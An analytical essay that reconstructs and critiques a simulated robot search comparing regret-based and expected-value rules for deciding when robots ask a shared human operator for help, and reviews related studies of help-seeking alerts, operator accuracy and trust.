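Ranking requests is harder when agents can keep searching while they wait. Wang and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no score based only on a task's own features always picks the right question to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, serving A first has a slightly lower cost than serving B first (6.10 against 6.14). Adding task C, which only the human can resolve, gives serving B first the lower cost (7.36 against 7.65), because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the human free for C.

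Ranking the robots by confidence is enough in the Clemson task because a waiting robot gets no new information about its cell. If it could take a second reading while it waited, as the single sensor in the 2012 search study could, the best order would also depend on which robots were likely to resolve their uncertainty before the operator reached them.

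## What the search simulations found

Jiang and Wang compared the two rules in a simulated search, presented at the automation conference CASE in 2019. When the operator's time was cheap, robots following the regret rule used almost three times as many services as robots following the expected-value rule, and their team found every object, compared with two-thirds under the expected-value rule. When the operator's time was expensive, robots following the regret rule used a third as many services as those following the expected-value rule. At the study's prices, the extra objects found in the first case cost more than they were worth, unless waiting in line was treated as free.

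### The simulated team

Each of the ten robots had its own block of 10 by 10 cells, and 100 of the 1,000 cells held an object. The priors (0 to 0.2), the error cost (30) and the operator's speed (three answers per time step) were the same as in the earlier examples. Jiang and Wang generated the sensor readings once, at random, and used the same readings for both rules. For the regret rule, they used the Q and w of "subject 12", one of the students from the warehouse survey. Neither paper gives that student's parameters.

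The milder condition represents a decent sensor and a fresh operator, with a sensor accuracy of 0.7 and a cost of 1.5 per place in the queue. The harsher one represents a poor sensor and a very tired operator, with a sensor accuracy of 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, and a cost of 10 per place.

The search ended when the team had found all the objects. Each robot chose its next cell using a planner that looked many moves ahead and added a penalty for travel to the expected loss from a wrong reading at the new cell. Jiang and Wang demonstrate the planner in a separate example, with a sensor that is right 70% of the time on empty cells and 90% on full ones. In the two conditions they compared, the sensor is equally accurate on both kinds of cell, so the planner's formula, as printed, gives every cell the same expected loss (9 in the milder condition, 15 in the harsher), and only distance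 affects the route.

| | Milder: regret | Milder: expected value | Harsher: regret | Harsher: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue length | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.84 |
| Objects found | 100% | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| Services | 970 | 349 | 44 | 134 |
| Duration in steps | 385 | 168 | 58 | 72 |

Jiang and Wang think the table matches well with how an operator would want the team to behave. They argue that a fresh operator is willing to work harder to avoid losses, while a tired one would rather save the effort when it would improve the outcome only a little.

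They don't break the totals down by type of reading. The explanations below are reconstructions from the published settings.

### Why the milder totals came out as they did

The expected-value column is easy to recalculate. The priors average 0.1, so about 340 readings should be "present" and 660 "absent", as in the earlier example. Even at a prior of 0.2, a "present" reading is wrong 63% of the time, so acting on it loses 19 on average. Asking for help loses 15 at the tenth and last place in the queue, so the robot should ask after every "present" reading, however long the queue is.

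Robots with "absent" readings rarely get a place in line for the operator, even when the reading is doubtful, because a place is worth having only if no other robot is in line and the prior is above about 0.11.

That gives about 340 services plus a few more, and the simulation recorded 349. The team should then find the objects that the sensor detects, about 70 out of 100, plus one or two from the extra checks. It found 66, a shortfall within the normal range of chance. So the expected-value team found about as many objects as the sensor would have detected on its own, and the operator spent the search weeding out false alarms.

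The 970 services in the regret column must include roughly 630 for "absent" readings, which is nearly all the "absent" readings. The search may also have ended slightly early, because the last of 100 objects spread at random over 1,000 cells turns up after about 990 cells on average. The robots therefore asked for help at nearly every cell they visited.

This result implies that subject 12 had a very steep Q, a strong distortion of probabilities or some of both. The station puts the least confident robots first, so in a line of five the back places usually go to robots with "absent" readings. Waiting in fifth place carries a penalty of 7.5. A robot with an "absent" reading and a prior of 0.1 compares differences of 7.5 and 22.5, and the odds that its reading is right are 21 to 1. Without probability weighting, it waits in fifth place only if Q grows more than 21-fold when the difference triples,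 and squaring the difference gives only ninefold growth. With Prelec's weighting and an exponent of 0.65, about sevenfold growth is enough.

The long search took 385 steps largely because the operator could give only three answers per step. At that rate, 970 services take at least 324 steps. The expected-value team's 349 services needed only 117 steps of the operator's time, so the length of its 168-step search depended more on how fast the robots covered the ground.

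The published totals also show how busy the operator was. By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average time a request spent in line equals the average queue length times the duration, divided by the number of services.

| | Milder: regret | Milder: expected value | Harsher: regret | Harsher: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services per step | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Share of operator's capacity used | 84% | 69% | 25% | 62% |
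| Average steps in line | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Under the regret rule, a robot in the milder condition asked for help nearly three times as often and waited about twice as long for each answer. The operator worked at 84% of capacity for more than twice as many steps.

### A search that stopped early

In the harsher condition, the sensor gives no information, so the robot's confidence depends entirely on the prior. An "absent" reading is wrong at most 20% of the time, so acting on it carries an average penalty of at most 6. Even the first place in the queue carries a penalty of 10, so an expected-value robot should never ask about an "absent" reading. A "present" reading is wrong at least 80% of the time, and acting on it carries an average penalty of at least 24, so asking is justified at the first place, with a penalty of 10, and the second, with a penalty of 20. The third place carries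 a penalty of 30, the same as a certain error, so expected value can never justify a queue of more than two.

The results fit this limit well. The line averaged 1.84 robots, and the operator answered 1.86 requests per step, so the operator must have answered almost every request in the same step it joined the line.

But the number of objects found is too low for a full search. Half of all readings are "present", whether or not the cell holds an object. A robot that the station turns away acts on its own reading, so it reports an object. If the robots had covered all 1,000 cells, the team should have found about 50 of the 100 objects under either rule, but it found 19 and 15. The searches were also too short. They lasted 72 and 58 steps, while a robot with 100 cells to visit needs at least 100 steps if it reads one cell per step.

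Both oddities disappear if the team stopped once it had *reported* 100 objects, counting false alarms as finds. Jiang and Wang state only that the search ends when the team has found all the objects, and in the field the robots could not tell a real find from an unchecked false alarm.

About a tenth of "present" readings are real. Each one adds a reported object unless the operator checks it and finds the cell empty, as happens in about nine of every ten checks. With S services, the team therefore needs about 100 + 0.9 × S "present" readings to report 100 objects.

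| | Regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Services, as published | 44 | 134 |
| "Present" readings needed | 140 | 221 |
| Cells visited | 279 | 441 |
| Objects found, reconstructed | 14 | 22 |
| Objects found, as published | 15 | 19 |

Both predictions are well within the range of chance. In the milder condition, the same rule would never have stopped the expected-value team early, because the operator checked every "present" reading and the number of finds stayed at 66.

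If this is what happened, the regret team found fewer objects because it left more of the field unsearched, not because it searched each cell less well. It would have left more false alarms unchecked, and so reached 100 reports and stopped sooner.

Some details still don't fit. Visiting 441 cells in 72 steps is about six readings per step, not ten, so the robots must have spent some steps travelling or waiting. At six readings per step, a line capped at two robots would average 1.88, close to the published 1.84. The regret team's line also looks too short. With any convex Q and no weighting, the first place in line is worth taking after every "present" reading in this condition, and nearly every step should produce at least one such reading. The team should therefore have used about one service per step, but it used 0.76.

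The 2019 algorithm can turn away robots that would accept a place nearer the front. This fault could explain the shortfall, but not the expected-value column. As printed, the algorithm would turn away every robot whenever three or more had "present" readings, leaving the operator idle for most of the search. The code Jiang and Wang ran must therefore have differed from the printed steps, at least for the expected-value team.

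### Pricing the extra finds

In the milder condition, the regret team found 34 more objects than the expected-value team, which saved 1,020 at 30 per object. It also used 621 more services, so the savings outweigh the added service costs only if each extra service costs less than 1,020/621, or about 1.64. Only the first place in the queue costs that little, and the regret team's queue averaged five robots.

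These extra services found only one object for every 18 checks because they were used on "absent" readings. The expected-value team's services found one for every five.

The total depends on how one charges for waiting, which Jiang and Wang don't do in their results. Three ways of charging are possible with the published figures:

| Price of a service | Regret: total cost | Expected value: total cost |
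|---|---|---|
| Always 1.5, as if nobody waited | 1,455 | 1,544 |
| The place from which the operator answers | at least 2,633 | at most 2,066 |
| The average place in the line | about 4,365 | about 1,884 |

Each total is the cost of the services plus 30 for each missed object. False alarms add nothing because the operator is assumed to have checked every "present" reading under both rules. Time affects the total only through the queue.

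The middle row gives limits because the published totals don't show how many requests the operator answered in each step. Answering one request from the front of the line costs 1.5, two cost 4.5 and three cost 9. The regret team's cost for 970 answered requests in 385 steps is lowest if the operator answered three in 200 of the steps and two in the other 185, for a total of 2,633. The expected-value team's cost is highest if the operator answered requests in threes whenever possible. That comes to 1,046, and the 34 missed objects add 1,020. The regret rule's search therefore costs at least 567 more, even under the assumptions most favourable to it.

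The bottom row includes a penalty for a robot's place in line while it waits, because robots further back are assumed to hold up more of the search. In a line of five, the average place is third, which carries a penalty of 4.5. In a line of 2.3, the average place is 1.65, which carries a penalty of about 2.5. This estimate is rough because the length of the line varied, but even a large error would not close the gap of nearly 2,500.

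The regret rule does better only in the top row, by 89. If waiting really were free, though, the expected-value rule at a flat price of 1.5 would beat both teams' policies. It would also check the "absent" readings from cells with priors above 0.11. On average it would use about 629 services and find 91 objects, at a total cost of about 1,213. The simulated expected-value team didn't do this because its robots counted the cost of queueing.

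An error cost of 30 may be too low, especially if the missed object is a person. The regret team's search breaks even at an error cost of 27 with free waiting and about 103 with the average-place price. But at 103 the expected-value rule would also let a robot with an "absent" reading and a prior of 0.1 take a place as far back as third, whereas at 30 it refuses that robot any place. The 349 services in the table are what expected value recommends at an error cost of 30, and they are little guide to what it would recommend for a search with lives at stake.

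### What the harsher condition cost

The harsher condition can't be priced in the same way, because Jiang and Wang don't report false alarms, which also cost 30 each. Without them, the regret rule appears to win easily, since its team used 90 fewer services, at 10 or 20 each, and found only four fewer objects, worth 120. But most of the operator's work was catching false alarms. Each check of a "present" reading saved at least 24 on average and cost no more than 20, so the expected-value team was right to ask, taking one reading at a time.

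The answer changes again if the team searches until it has reported 100 objects, because avoiding a false alarm then only sends the robots further into the field, where they soon raise another. The expected-value team would end with 81 false alarms and 81 objects still missing, and the regret team with 85 of each. The expected-value team's extra services would cost at least 1,300 but prevent only four false alarms and four misses, saving 240 in total.

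On this reconstruction, the regret team's total cost was at least 5,540, more than 1,000 lower than the other team's. This is weak support for the regret rule, because never asking would have produced a lower total. A team that reported every "present" reading unchecked would have found about ten objects, with 90 false alarms and 90 misses, for a total of 5,400. Reporting the whole field as empty, without switching the robots on, would have brought the total down to 3,000. When the sensor is useless and asking the operator adds this much to the total, the rule that asks least looks best, whatever its reasons.

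### The other Clemson simulations

In 2015, Wang compared simulated searches with and without regret. The abstract reports that regret brought human-like caution and risk-taking into the team's decisions, but it does not report that regret improved the search. Liao extended the approach from search to assembly, where a person and a robot share visual detection. Rahman, Liao and colleagues also applied it to manufacturing in *Regret-Based Allocation of Autonomy in Shared Visual Detection for Human–Robot Collaborative Assembly* (2017).

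In the warehouse paper, Jiang and Wang promised to test whether a measured regret model helps a team work better. The 2019 simulation is the first test with published numbers for both rules, and its conclusion refers only to "appealing effects".

*Risk-aware Decision-making in Human-multi-robot Collaborative Search*, which made the stronger claim in 2022, uses data from three people in its simulation instead of one. The data come from the group's 2021 work on personalised models. Jiang and Wang put the simulation code and data online, so other researchers can check how the advantage arises.

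The results depend heavily on how success is measured. If the score is the average cost and the places' costs are set as in 2019, all orders of the same robots tie, so any advantage has to come from serving different robots or more of them. The regret-based order wins by definition if the score is the sum of regret-adjusted advantages, because it maximises that sum.

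## What the simulations can and cannot show

The 2019 simulation showed that, with an error cost of 30, robots that copied subject 12 asked for help more often than expected-value robots when each place in line cost 1.5 (970 services against 349), and less often when it cost 10 (44 against 134). The sizes of these gaps are established only for one student's regret function on one map. The simulation also showed that a station can apply the regret rule to ten robots at every step of a search, and the 2022 proof that sorting is enough makes this easier.

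Jiang and Wang credit the regret team's higher accuracy to its risk aversion and call its decisions "more acceptable" from the operator's perspective. In *Risk-aware Decision-making in Human-multi-robot Collaborative Search*, they add that risk-awareness "renders improved performance". The 2019 simulation can't support these claims because it didn't compare the regret rule with what expected value can achieve for the same effort.

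### An operator who is never wrong

The regret team found all 100 objects because the operator looked at nearly every cell and never made a mistake. With such an operator, how the robots choose what to ask about hardly matters. If they asked about 970 of the 1,000 cells, chosen at random, and trusted the sensor on the other 30, they would miss about one object.

Suppose instead that the operator is right 95% of the time, on both full and empty cells. Of the regret team's 621 extra services, about 34 found an object and the other 587 went to empty cells, most of which the sensor had already read correctly. This operator would find 32 of the 34 objects but would also report objects in 29 of the empty cells, so the 621 services would leave the team with three fewer errors. At an accuracy of about 94.5%, the extra services would add as many errors as they removed, and below that they would add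 more.

Operator errors would reduce the benefit of the expected-value team's services much less, because most of the readings it sent to the operator were wrong. Of its 349 services, about 283 exposed a false alarm. An operator with 95% accuracy would still expose 269 of those and would mistakenly dismiss about three of the 66 real objects.

These figures depend mainly on how accurately the operator judges empty cells, where nearly all the extra checks occur. An operator who sometimes misses an object but almost never reports one that isn't there would preserve most of the regret team's advantage in accuracy.

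### Costs that one choice passes to the next

Which team did better depends on the measure. A robot that asks about every cell finds the most objects. No rule has a lower average cost for a single choice than the expected-value rule, because it always picks the option with the lower expected cost. Neither result needs a simulation, but comparing the rules over a whole search does, because one robot's request can change the costs that other robots face later, and the expected-value rule doesn't account for this.

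When a robot gets an "absent" reading from a cell with a prior of 0.2, acting on it costs 2.9 on average and first place in line costs 1.5, so asking saves 1.4. But if the operator is slow and still busy with this request when a second robot gets a "present" reading, the second robot has to wait in second place, which costs 1.5 more than first. The first robot's request then leaves the team worse off by 0.1. A station with both requests could refuse the weaker one, but here the second hadn't arrived yet. The first robot should not have asked if the chance of such a request was above about 94%.

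Naor's model of balking has the same problem. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton, 2026) explains that each customer does best to join the queue up to some length, but the length that is best for all customers together is strictly shorter, because each person who joins delays others. Expected-value robots may therefore ask for help slightly too often for the good of the team. The regret rule makes them ask even more often when the operator costs little, which worsens the problem. When the operator costs a lot, the rule makes them ask less often, which might lower the team's total cost by accident.

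In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) simulated delivery robots that sometimes get stuck and need a person to free them. To measure the gain from looking further ahead, they compared rules that looked only one or two steps ahead with a rule that sent operators to the robots with the highest Whittle indices. A robot's Whittle index is the penalty for using an operator at which help would be only just worthwhile, counting the effects on the rest of the robot's trip. The index rule performed better on average than the short-sighted rules, and in cases small enough to solve exactly it came close to the best possible policy.

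Wang and colleagues built a policy for AI agents that share one human. It estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

So a better rule than one-choice expected value exists for a shared operator. But both of these policies do better because they work out average costs further into the future. The regret rule looks no further ahead than the expected-value rule, and only changes how much each difference weighs. Jiang and Wang's robots also plan their routes separately from their requests, so a robot doesn't avoid difficult cells when the operator is busy. Jiang and Wang acknowledge that the two decisions affect each other and leave this to future work.

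### Comparing the rules at equal effort

More checks by a perfect operator can only improve accuracy, so comparing a team that used 970 services with one that used 349 can't show whether the regret team chose its checks well.

Research on classifiers that hand over uncertain cases has a standard way to avoid this problem. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes the usual curve, which plots accuracy against coverage (the share of cases the machine handles alone) as the threshold changes. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the error rate at fixed coverage of 80% and 90%, so that no method can look more accurate just by answering less often.

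For the search robots, this comparison can be made on paper. Suppose every request costs the same and every error costs the same. Each rule then has a single asking threshold, with or without probability weighting. Both rules therefore go through the readings in the same order, starting with the least certain, and differ only in where they stop. If a designer adjusts either rule until both use the same number of services, they ask about the same cells and make the same errors. (When several readings tie at the threshold, the two have to break the tie in the same way.)

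Franc and colleagues proved that, for a given coverage, the optimal rule is a threshold on expected loss. When every error has the same loss, that rule is a threshold on confidence, so no other rule can improve on ranking cases by confidence.

The table shows what a team would achieve on average at different levels of effort in the milder condition, assuming that the robots visit all 1,000 cells and that every request carries the same penalty.

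| Services | Readings checked | Objects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 70 | 270 |
| 340 | every "present" | 70 | 0 |
| 629 | also "absent", priors above 0.11 | 91 | 0 |
| 828 | also "absent", priors above 0.05 | 98 | 0 |
| 970 | also "absent", priors above 0.01 | 99.9 | 0 |

The table's trade-off between services and missed objects applies to both rules. An expected-value team would also find practically every object if it used 970 services, and a regret team would also miss almost 30 if it used 349.

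*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, warns that a comparison at one operating point may not hold at another. In one of its tests, one confidence score led by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point, while another did better over the curve as a whole, though neither lead was conclusive. This can happen when two methods rank the cases differently. When prices are fixed, the two search rules rank the cases identically, so they perform equally at every point on the curve.

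### An expected-value robot with a higher error cost

A designer can make an expected-value robot ask more often just by raising the error cost. At a flat price of 1.5, an error cost of about 405 would produce 970 services.

A queue changes the figures because places further back cost more. After an "absent" reading at a cell with a prior of 0.1, the chance of an error is 1 in 22. Third place costs 4.5, so an expected-value robot will wait there if an error costs more than 22 × 4.5 = 99. Raising the error cost from 30 to 100 would therefore make it ask about this typical "absent" reading even in third place, which is as far back as a robot using squared regret would go. The expected-value robot would accept fifth place only if an error cost more than 165.

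Jiang and Wang could have simulated this robot by changing one number. Without that simulation, a reader can't tell whether the regret team was accurate because of regret or simply because it treated missed objects as more serious.

The repriced robot doesn't copy the regret rule exactly, however. The table gives the last place in line that each robot would accept after an "absent" reading, when each place costs 1.5:

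| Prior | Expected value, error cost 30 | Expected value, error cost 100 | Squared regret, error cost 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1st | 6th | 4th |
| 0.1 | none | 3rd | 3rd |
| 0.05 | none | 1st | 2nd |

The two robots on the right behave the same way in the middle row and differently in the others. To accept the same readings as the squared-regret robot, an expected-value robot would need a different error cost for each place: 543 for the first, 149 for the third and 30 for the tenth. The squared-regret robot in effect treats an error as far worse when the operator is free than when the operator is busy.

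The two rules are no longer equivalent when the queue changes. Suppose two teams, one following each rule, use the same number of services. In quiet periods, the regret team uses more of them on fairly safe readings, such as the one with a prior of 0.05, which hides an object only 2.2% of the time. In busy periods, it drops doubtful readings that the repriced team would keep in line, such as the one with a prior of 0.2, which hides an object 9.7% of the time. The repriced team should therefore find more objects per service, but its robots may wait longer.

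The difference also compounds. Each accepted request lengthens the queue, so the next robot to ask must wait longer for help, and after a few steps the two teams no longer face the same choices. Only a simulation could show how much this affects a whole search.

### One map and one student

The 2019 simulation changed the sensor and the price of the operator together. Jiang and Wang's explanation of the reversal mentions both the poor detection and the tired operator, but their formula points to the price. The table gives the last place in line that a robot would accept at a cell with a prior of 0.1, for the two combinations that Jiang and Wang ran and the two that they didn't:

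| Sensor accuracy | Cost per place | "Absent": expected value | "Absent": squared regret | "Present": expected value | "Present": squared regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (run) | 1.5 | none | 3rd | any | any |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1st | 4th | any | any |
| 0.7 | 10 | none | none | 2nd | 1st |
| 0.5 (run) | 10 | none | none | 2nd | 2nd |

With either sensor, the robot asks for help more often under the regret rule than under expected value when the price is low, while at the high price it asks less often or equally often. A poor sensor changes how many readings are doubtful, but it doesn't make a risk-averse robot risk-seeking.

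Using the same stored sensor readings for both rules was sensible, because neither team could then win through luckier readings. But one stored set gives only one result for each rule, and the paper reports no spread. The gap between 970 and 349 services is too large for chance to explain, but chance could explain the gap between 15 and 19 objects, since counts of that size typically vary by about four from one random map to another. Even the 66% in the milder condition is uncertain, because the expected-value team could easily have found 75 objects on another draw of the readings.

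Jiang and Wang give no reason for choosing subject 12. People differ too much for one student, or even the three people in the 2022 simulation, to show what the regret rule does in general. Andersson and colleagues found many people whose Q flattens out at large differences, and a robot that copied such a person would ask less often than an expected-value robot in the milder condition. For example, if Q raises differences to the power 0.8, the robot asks about an "absent" reading in first place only when the prior is above 0.18, compared with 0.11 under expected value. With such a person's parameters, the same simulation would have shown that regret makes the team bolder and less accurate.

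Both searches ended early in the harsher condition, with more than 80 objects unfound, and Jiang and Wang don't explain why. If the teams counted false alarms as finds, as the totals suggest, both found about five objects for every 100 cells they visited, so their accuracy did not differ.

The simulation doesn't show whether operators would accept the requests for help, because no operator took part and Jiang and Wang didn't ask any for their opinion of the results. Their argument about fresh and tired operators may be true, but the warehouse survey can't confirm it, because the students who took it considered one pick at a time. A person who would call the worker to any single shelf might still object to a team that asks for help at 97% of its cells.

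### A simulation that would separate the rules

A fairer test could keep the ten robots, the 1,000 cells and the queue. Every robot should visit its whole block, so that no team scores differently because it stopped sooner. Each rule should run at many settings of the error cost, from values so low that the robots never ask to values so high that they always do. This would give a curve for each rule and let the experimenter compare objects found, false alarms and time in line at equal numbers of services. A second comparison at equal operator time would be useful because longer searches take up more of the operator's time.

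The expected-value robot should be carefully tuned before it is used as a comparison. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) do this for the simple rule they hope to beat. (This is Yanran Jiang of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, not Longsheng Jiang of the Clemson studies.) Their robot explores tunnels and learns from past missions when a person's help is likely to be useful. The simple rule sends an alert when the robot has barely moved for 12 seconds or has explored nothing new for 10. They chose these thresholds by trying many values on practice missions, then tested the rule on different maps. The Clemson expected-value robot would be much harder to beat if its error cost were tuned in the same way instead of fixed at 30.

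Errors should also differ in cost, because the two rules then disagree about which readings to check even when every request has the same price. Suppose two readings arrive together and the operator has time for only one, at a request cost of 1.5:

| | Error cost | Chance of error | Average loss from acting | Net advantage of asking, squared regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | 10 | 20% | 2.0 | 12.7 |
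| Reading B | 100 | 1.5% | 1.5 | 143.3 |

The expected-value robot asks about A and the regret robot asks about B. Over 1,000 such pairs, both use 1,000 services. The expected-value team suffers 15 losses of 100, totalling 1,500, and the regret team suffers 200 losses of 10, totalling 2,000. The regret team loses 500 more but avoids every large loss. Some owners would accept that, as would an expected-utility maximiser who considers a loss of 100 more than about 13 times as bad as a loss of 10. The simulation should therefore also include a robot with a curved utility and versions of the regret robot that have only Q or only w. Adding a robot that plans for the whole run, as the ones with a Whittle index do, would show how much any of these rules loses by taking one choice at a time.

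Dahiya and colleagues' study is a good model for how many runs to use. They generated 100 random problems, ran each policy 500 times on each problem and showed the standard deviations. In the search task, 100 maps would be enough to estimate the average number of objects the expected-value team finds, to within about one object. Both rules should be tested on the same maps and readings, as they were in 2019, so that the experimenter can compare their results on each map.

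The regret functions should come from many people, starting with all twelve students from the warehouse survey, and the curve used to fit them should allow a concave Q. The results should show variation between people separately from variation between maps. If the regret rule helps with some people's parameters and hurts with others', an average would hide that difference, which is what a designer most needs to know.

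The simulated operators should make mistakes like those of real people. Jiang and colleagues built theirs from recordings of 27 people who had guided a robot by giving it points to drive to. They split the people into novices and experts, trained a separate model of each group's choices, and gave each simulated operator a typical distance to the next point that stayed fixed throughout a mission. For the search task, an experimenter could similarly show people camera images of full and empty cells, record how often each person misreads them, and build one simulated operator from each record. The images should be the same ones that the robot's sensor has classified, because the regret rule's choices depend on how often the person and the sensor are wrong about the same cell, and the experimenter couldn't measure that with different images.

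## What tests with real operators add

The search simulations had no human operator. Jiang and Wang assumed that the operator's answers are always right, that the number of services measures human effort, and that answering one request doesn't affect how the operator treats the next. Several studies with real operators have measured these things, but none of them tests a regret rule, and no published study appears to compare regret and expected value rules with real operators.

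### A rule learned from past missions

Jiang and colleagues at CSIRO trained their tunnel-exploring robot on records of 134 simulated missions. At each step the robot can carry on or send an alert, and an operator who responds sets a point for it to drive to. The software applies the expected-value principle to a sequence of choices. It estimates the total reward each option would bring on average, including later rewards, and picks the option with the higher estimate.

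The reward depends mainly on whether the robot explores new ground:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A step with new ground explored | +1 |
| A step without | −1 |
| Alert, the person helps, the robot makes progress | between 6 and 11 |
| Alert, the person helps, no progress | −1 |
| Alert, nobody helps, the robot makes progress anyway | −1 |
| Alert, nobody helps, the robot stays stuck | +1 |

The reward for successful help rises with the area explored but soon levels off. If the formula uses square metres, the reward is 8.3 for one square metre and 10.9 for five. The formula subtracts nothing for the operator's time when the help works, so only the penalties for useless alerts limit how often the robot asks. A designer with ten robots per operator would have to add a penalty for each request.

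The simulations compared the learned policy with the fixed threshold and two more sophisticated rules, the score rule and LinUCB. Under the score rule, the robot predicts how far it would get alone and how much a person would help, and it asks for help when its own prospects are poor and the person's help looks useful. LinUCB, a standard learning algorithm, estimates each option's immediate reward in the current situation and adds a bonus for options whose reward is uncertain. The learned policy also accounts for later rewards, and its training includes the same two predictions that the score rule uses.

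| Rule | Area with experts (m²) | Area with novices (m²) | Area per alert, experts | Area per alert, novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 199.0 | 189.7 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Score rule | 218.6 | 205.4 | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 205.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Look-ahead without the predictions | 220.2 | 198.6 | 17.4 | 14.8 |
| Full policy | 232.0 | 217.0 | 21.1 | 16.7 |

LinUCB is the closest of these to the expected-value rule, because it considers one choice at a time. The full policy explored more than LinUCB, but looking ahead wasn't enough by itself to increase exploration. With both kinds of operator, the look-ahead version without the two predictions explored slightly less than LinUCB.

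### Fewer alerts and less work

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, outdoors. Each completed three ten-minute sessions in random order, one without alerts, one with the fixed threshold and one with the learned policy. Throughout, they also had to accept or reject the robot's object detections. The study did not test the score rule or LinUCB.

| | No alerts | Fixed threshold | Learned policy |
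|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Perceived workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy explored 14% more than the fixed threshold with 37% fewer alerts. Because it did better on both measures, ranking the two rules doesn't require deciding how much exploration an alert is worth. In the search simulation, the team that found more objects also used more services, so a ranking there does require such a tradeoff. Multiplying the averages suggests that the learned policy cut unsuccessful alerts from about nine per session to four, and successful ones only from about eight to seven.

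The workload scores come from NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. They fell by 7.8 points when people had the simple alerts, and by another 4.3 when the learned policy chose the alerts. People found the session without alerts the hardest because they had to keep watching the robot while they checked its detections. Several said that with alerts they didn't have to do both at once.

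That is a difficulty for any model that measures effort by counting services. In the search task, a team that never asks for help leaves the operator with nothing to do, but an operator who feels responsible for the result may worry about what the silent robots are getting wrong. Requests would then spare the operator some watching, which would offset part of the request cost, at least if the operator trusts the robot to ask when it should. This effect can't be estimated from the study, because its participants supervised one robot and were mostly novices. Jiang and colleagues leave the case of several robots competing for one operator to future work.

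### When help is worth less

Under the fixed threshold, the robot explored 8.3 square metres per alert with a simulated expert and 4.7 with a novice, so the same request can be worth nearly twice as much to one team as to another. The value of help also depends on the situation. When Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention, the robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help, but in some spots a person may know no better than the robot how to get out.

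For the search robot, this means that low confidence is not enough reason to ask. Take two cells, one in deep shadow and one in good light, with an error cost of 30 and a request cost of 1.5:

| Cell | Robot's confidence | Operator's accuracy | Average saving if the operator were perfect | Actual average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In shadow | 0.5 | 0.60 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| In good light | 0.8 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

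If the operator has time to check only one cell, a station programmed to treat every answer as correct will pick the cell in shadow, where the operator can hardly see more than the sensor detects. The cell in good light is the better choice. The 2022 proof that the station can simply sort robots by confidence doesn't apply here, because it assumes the operator is equally accurate at every cell.

The learned policy behaved as this example recommends. It sent most of its alerts when the robot was likely to do poorly alone, and in those cases it sent them more often when it predicted that help would be useful. In a chapter of *Trends in Control and Decision-Making for Human–Robot Collaboration Systems* (2017), Hong Cai and Yasamin Mostofi apply the same idea to several robots with one fallible operator. The robots predict how well the operator will see, then choose whether to ask for help, rely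 on their own judgement or gather more information. In simulation, this saved considerable resources.

### Asking and trust

A request can also change how the operator treats the robot afterwards. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 students at Michigan State University supervise a simulated robot arm that collected groceries from shelves, while they also kept a cursor inside a moving ball. The robot could try for an item or ask the student to steer the arm by joystick, and the student could interrupt any attempt. Left alone, the robot succeeded with 96% of easy items and 75% of hard ones, which had an obstacle in the way.

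The students rated their trust on an 11-point scale after each of 60 trials. In the model that Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted to the ratings, trust keeps 92% of its level from one trial to the next and then moves by an amount that depends on what happened:

| Event | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | +0.76 | +0.78 |
| The robot fails | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| The robot asks | +0.26 | +0.52 |
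| The student interrupts | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Whether asking raises trust depends on how much the student already trusts the robot and how hard the item is. A request about a hard item moves a student at 4 up to 4.2, but a student at 7 stays at about 7 because the 8% that fades cancels the gain. With a hard item, an uninterrupted attempt adds 0.48 on average, slightly less than the 0.52 from asking. With an easy item, which the robot would almost certainly have got right, an attempt adds 0.71 and asking adds only 0.26, so asking leaves trust nearly half a point lower than an attempt would. If search operators react in the same way, this counts against the regret rule when little value is placed on the operator's time, since most of the extra requests then concern "absent" readings that are correct.

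Trust affects whether the robot should ask for help, because a student who distrusts the robot is more likely to interrupt it. The team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 when it failed, earned 1 when it asked for help and got nothing when the student interrupted. An attempt at a hard item is worth 1.25 points on average if the student doesn't interrupt, so the robot should try only if the chance of being left alone is above 80%. In the fitted model, for a student who is keeping up well with the ball, that chance is 87% when trust is 7 and 75% when trust is 3. The attempt is then worth 1.09 points at the higher trust level and 0.94 at the lower, compared with 1 for asking. The robot should therefore try in the first case and ask in the second, even though its confidence and the points for each outcome are the same. Neither the regret rule nor the expected-value rule, as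 Jiang and Wang write them, accounts for this effect of trust.

Mangalindan and Srivastava used their model to plan five trials ahead. Their policy never asks about easy items. It asks about hard ones when the student's trust is low or when the student is doing badly at the ball task, which suggests that the student is watching the robot instead. Five new participants tried this policy and one that never asks. The median score was 65.75 with the planned requests and 57 without any, and there were 16 interruptions instead of 23. This comparison can show that some requests are useful, but not that trust is the best way to choose them. An expected-value rule that accounted for the chance of an interruption might have done as well.

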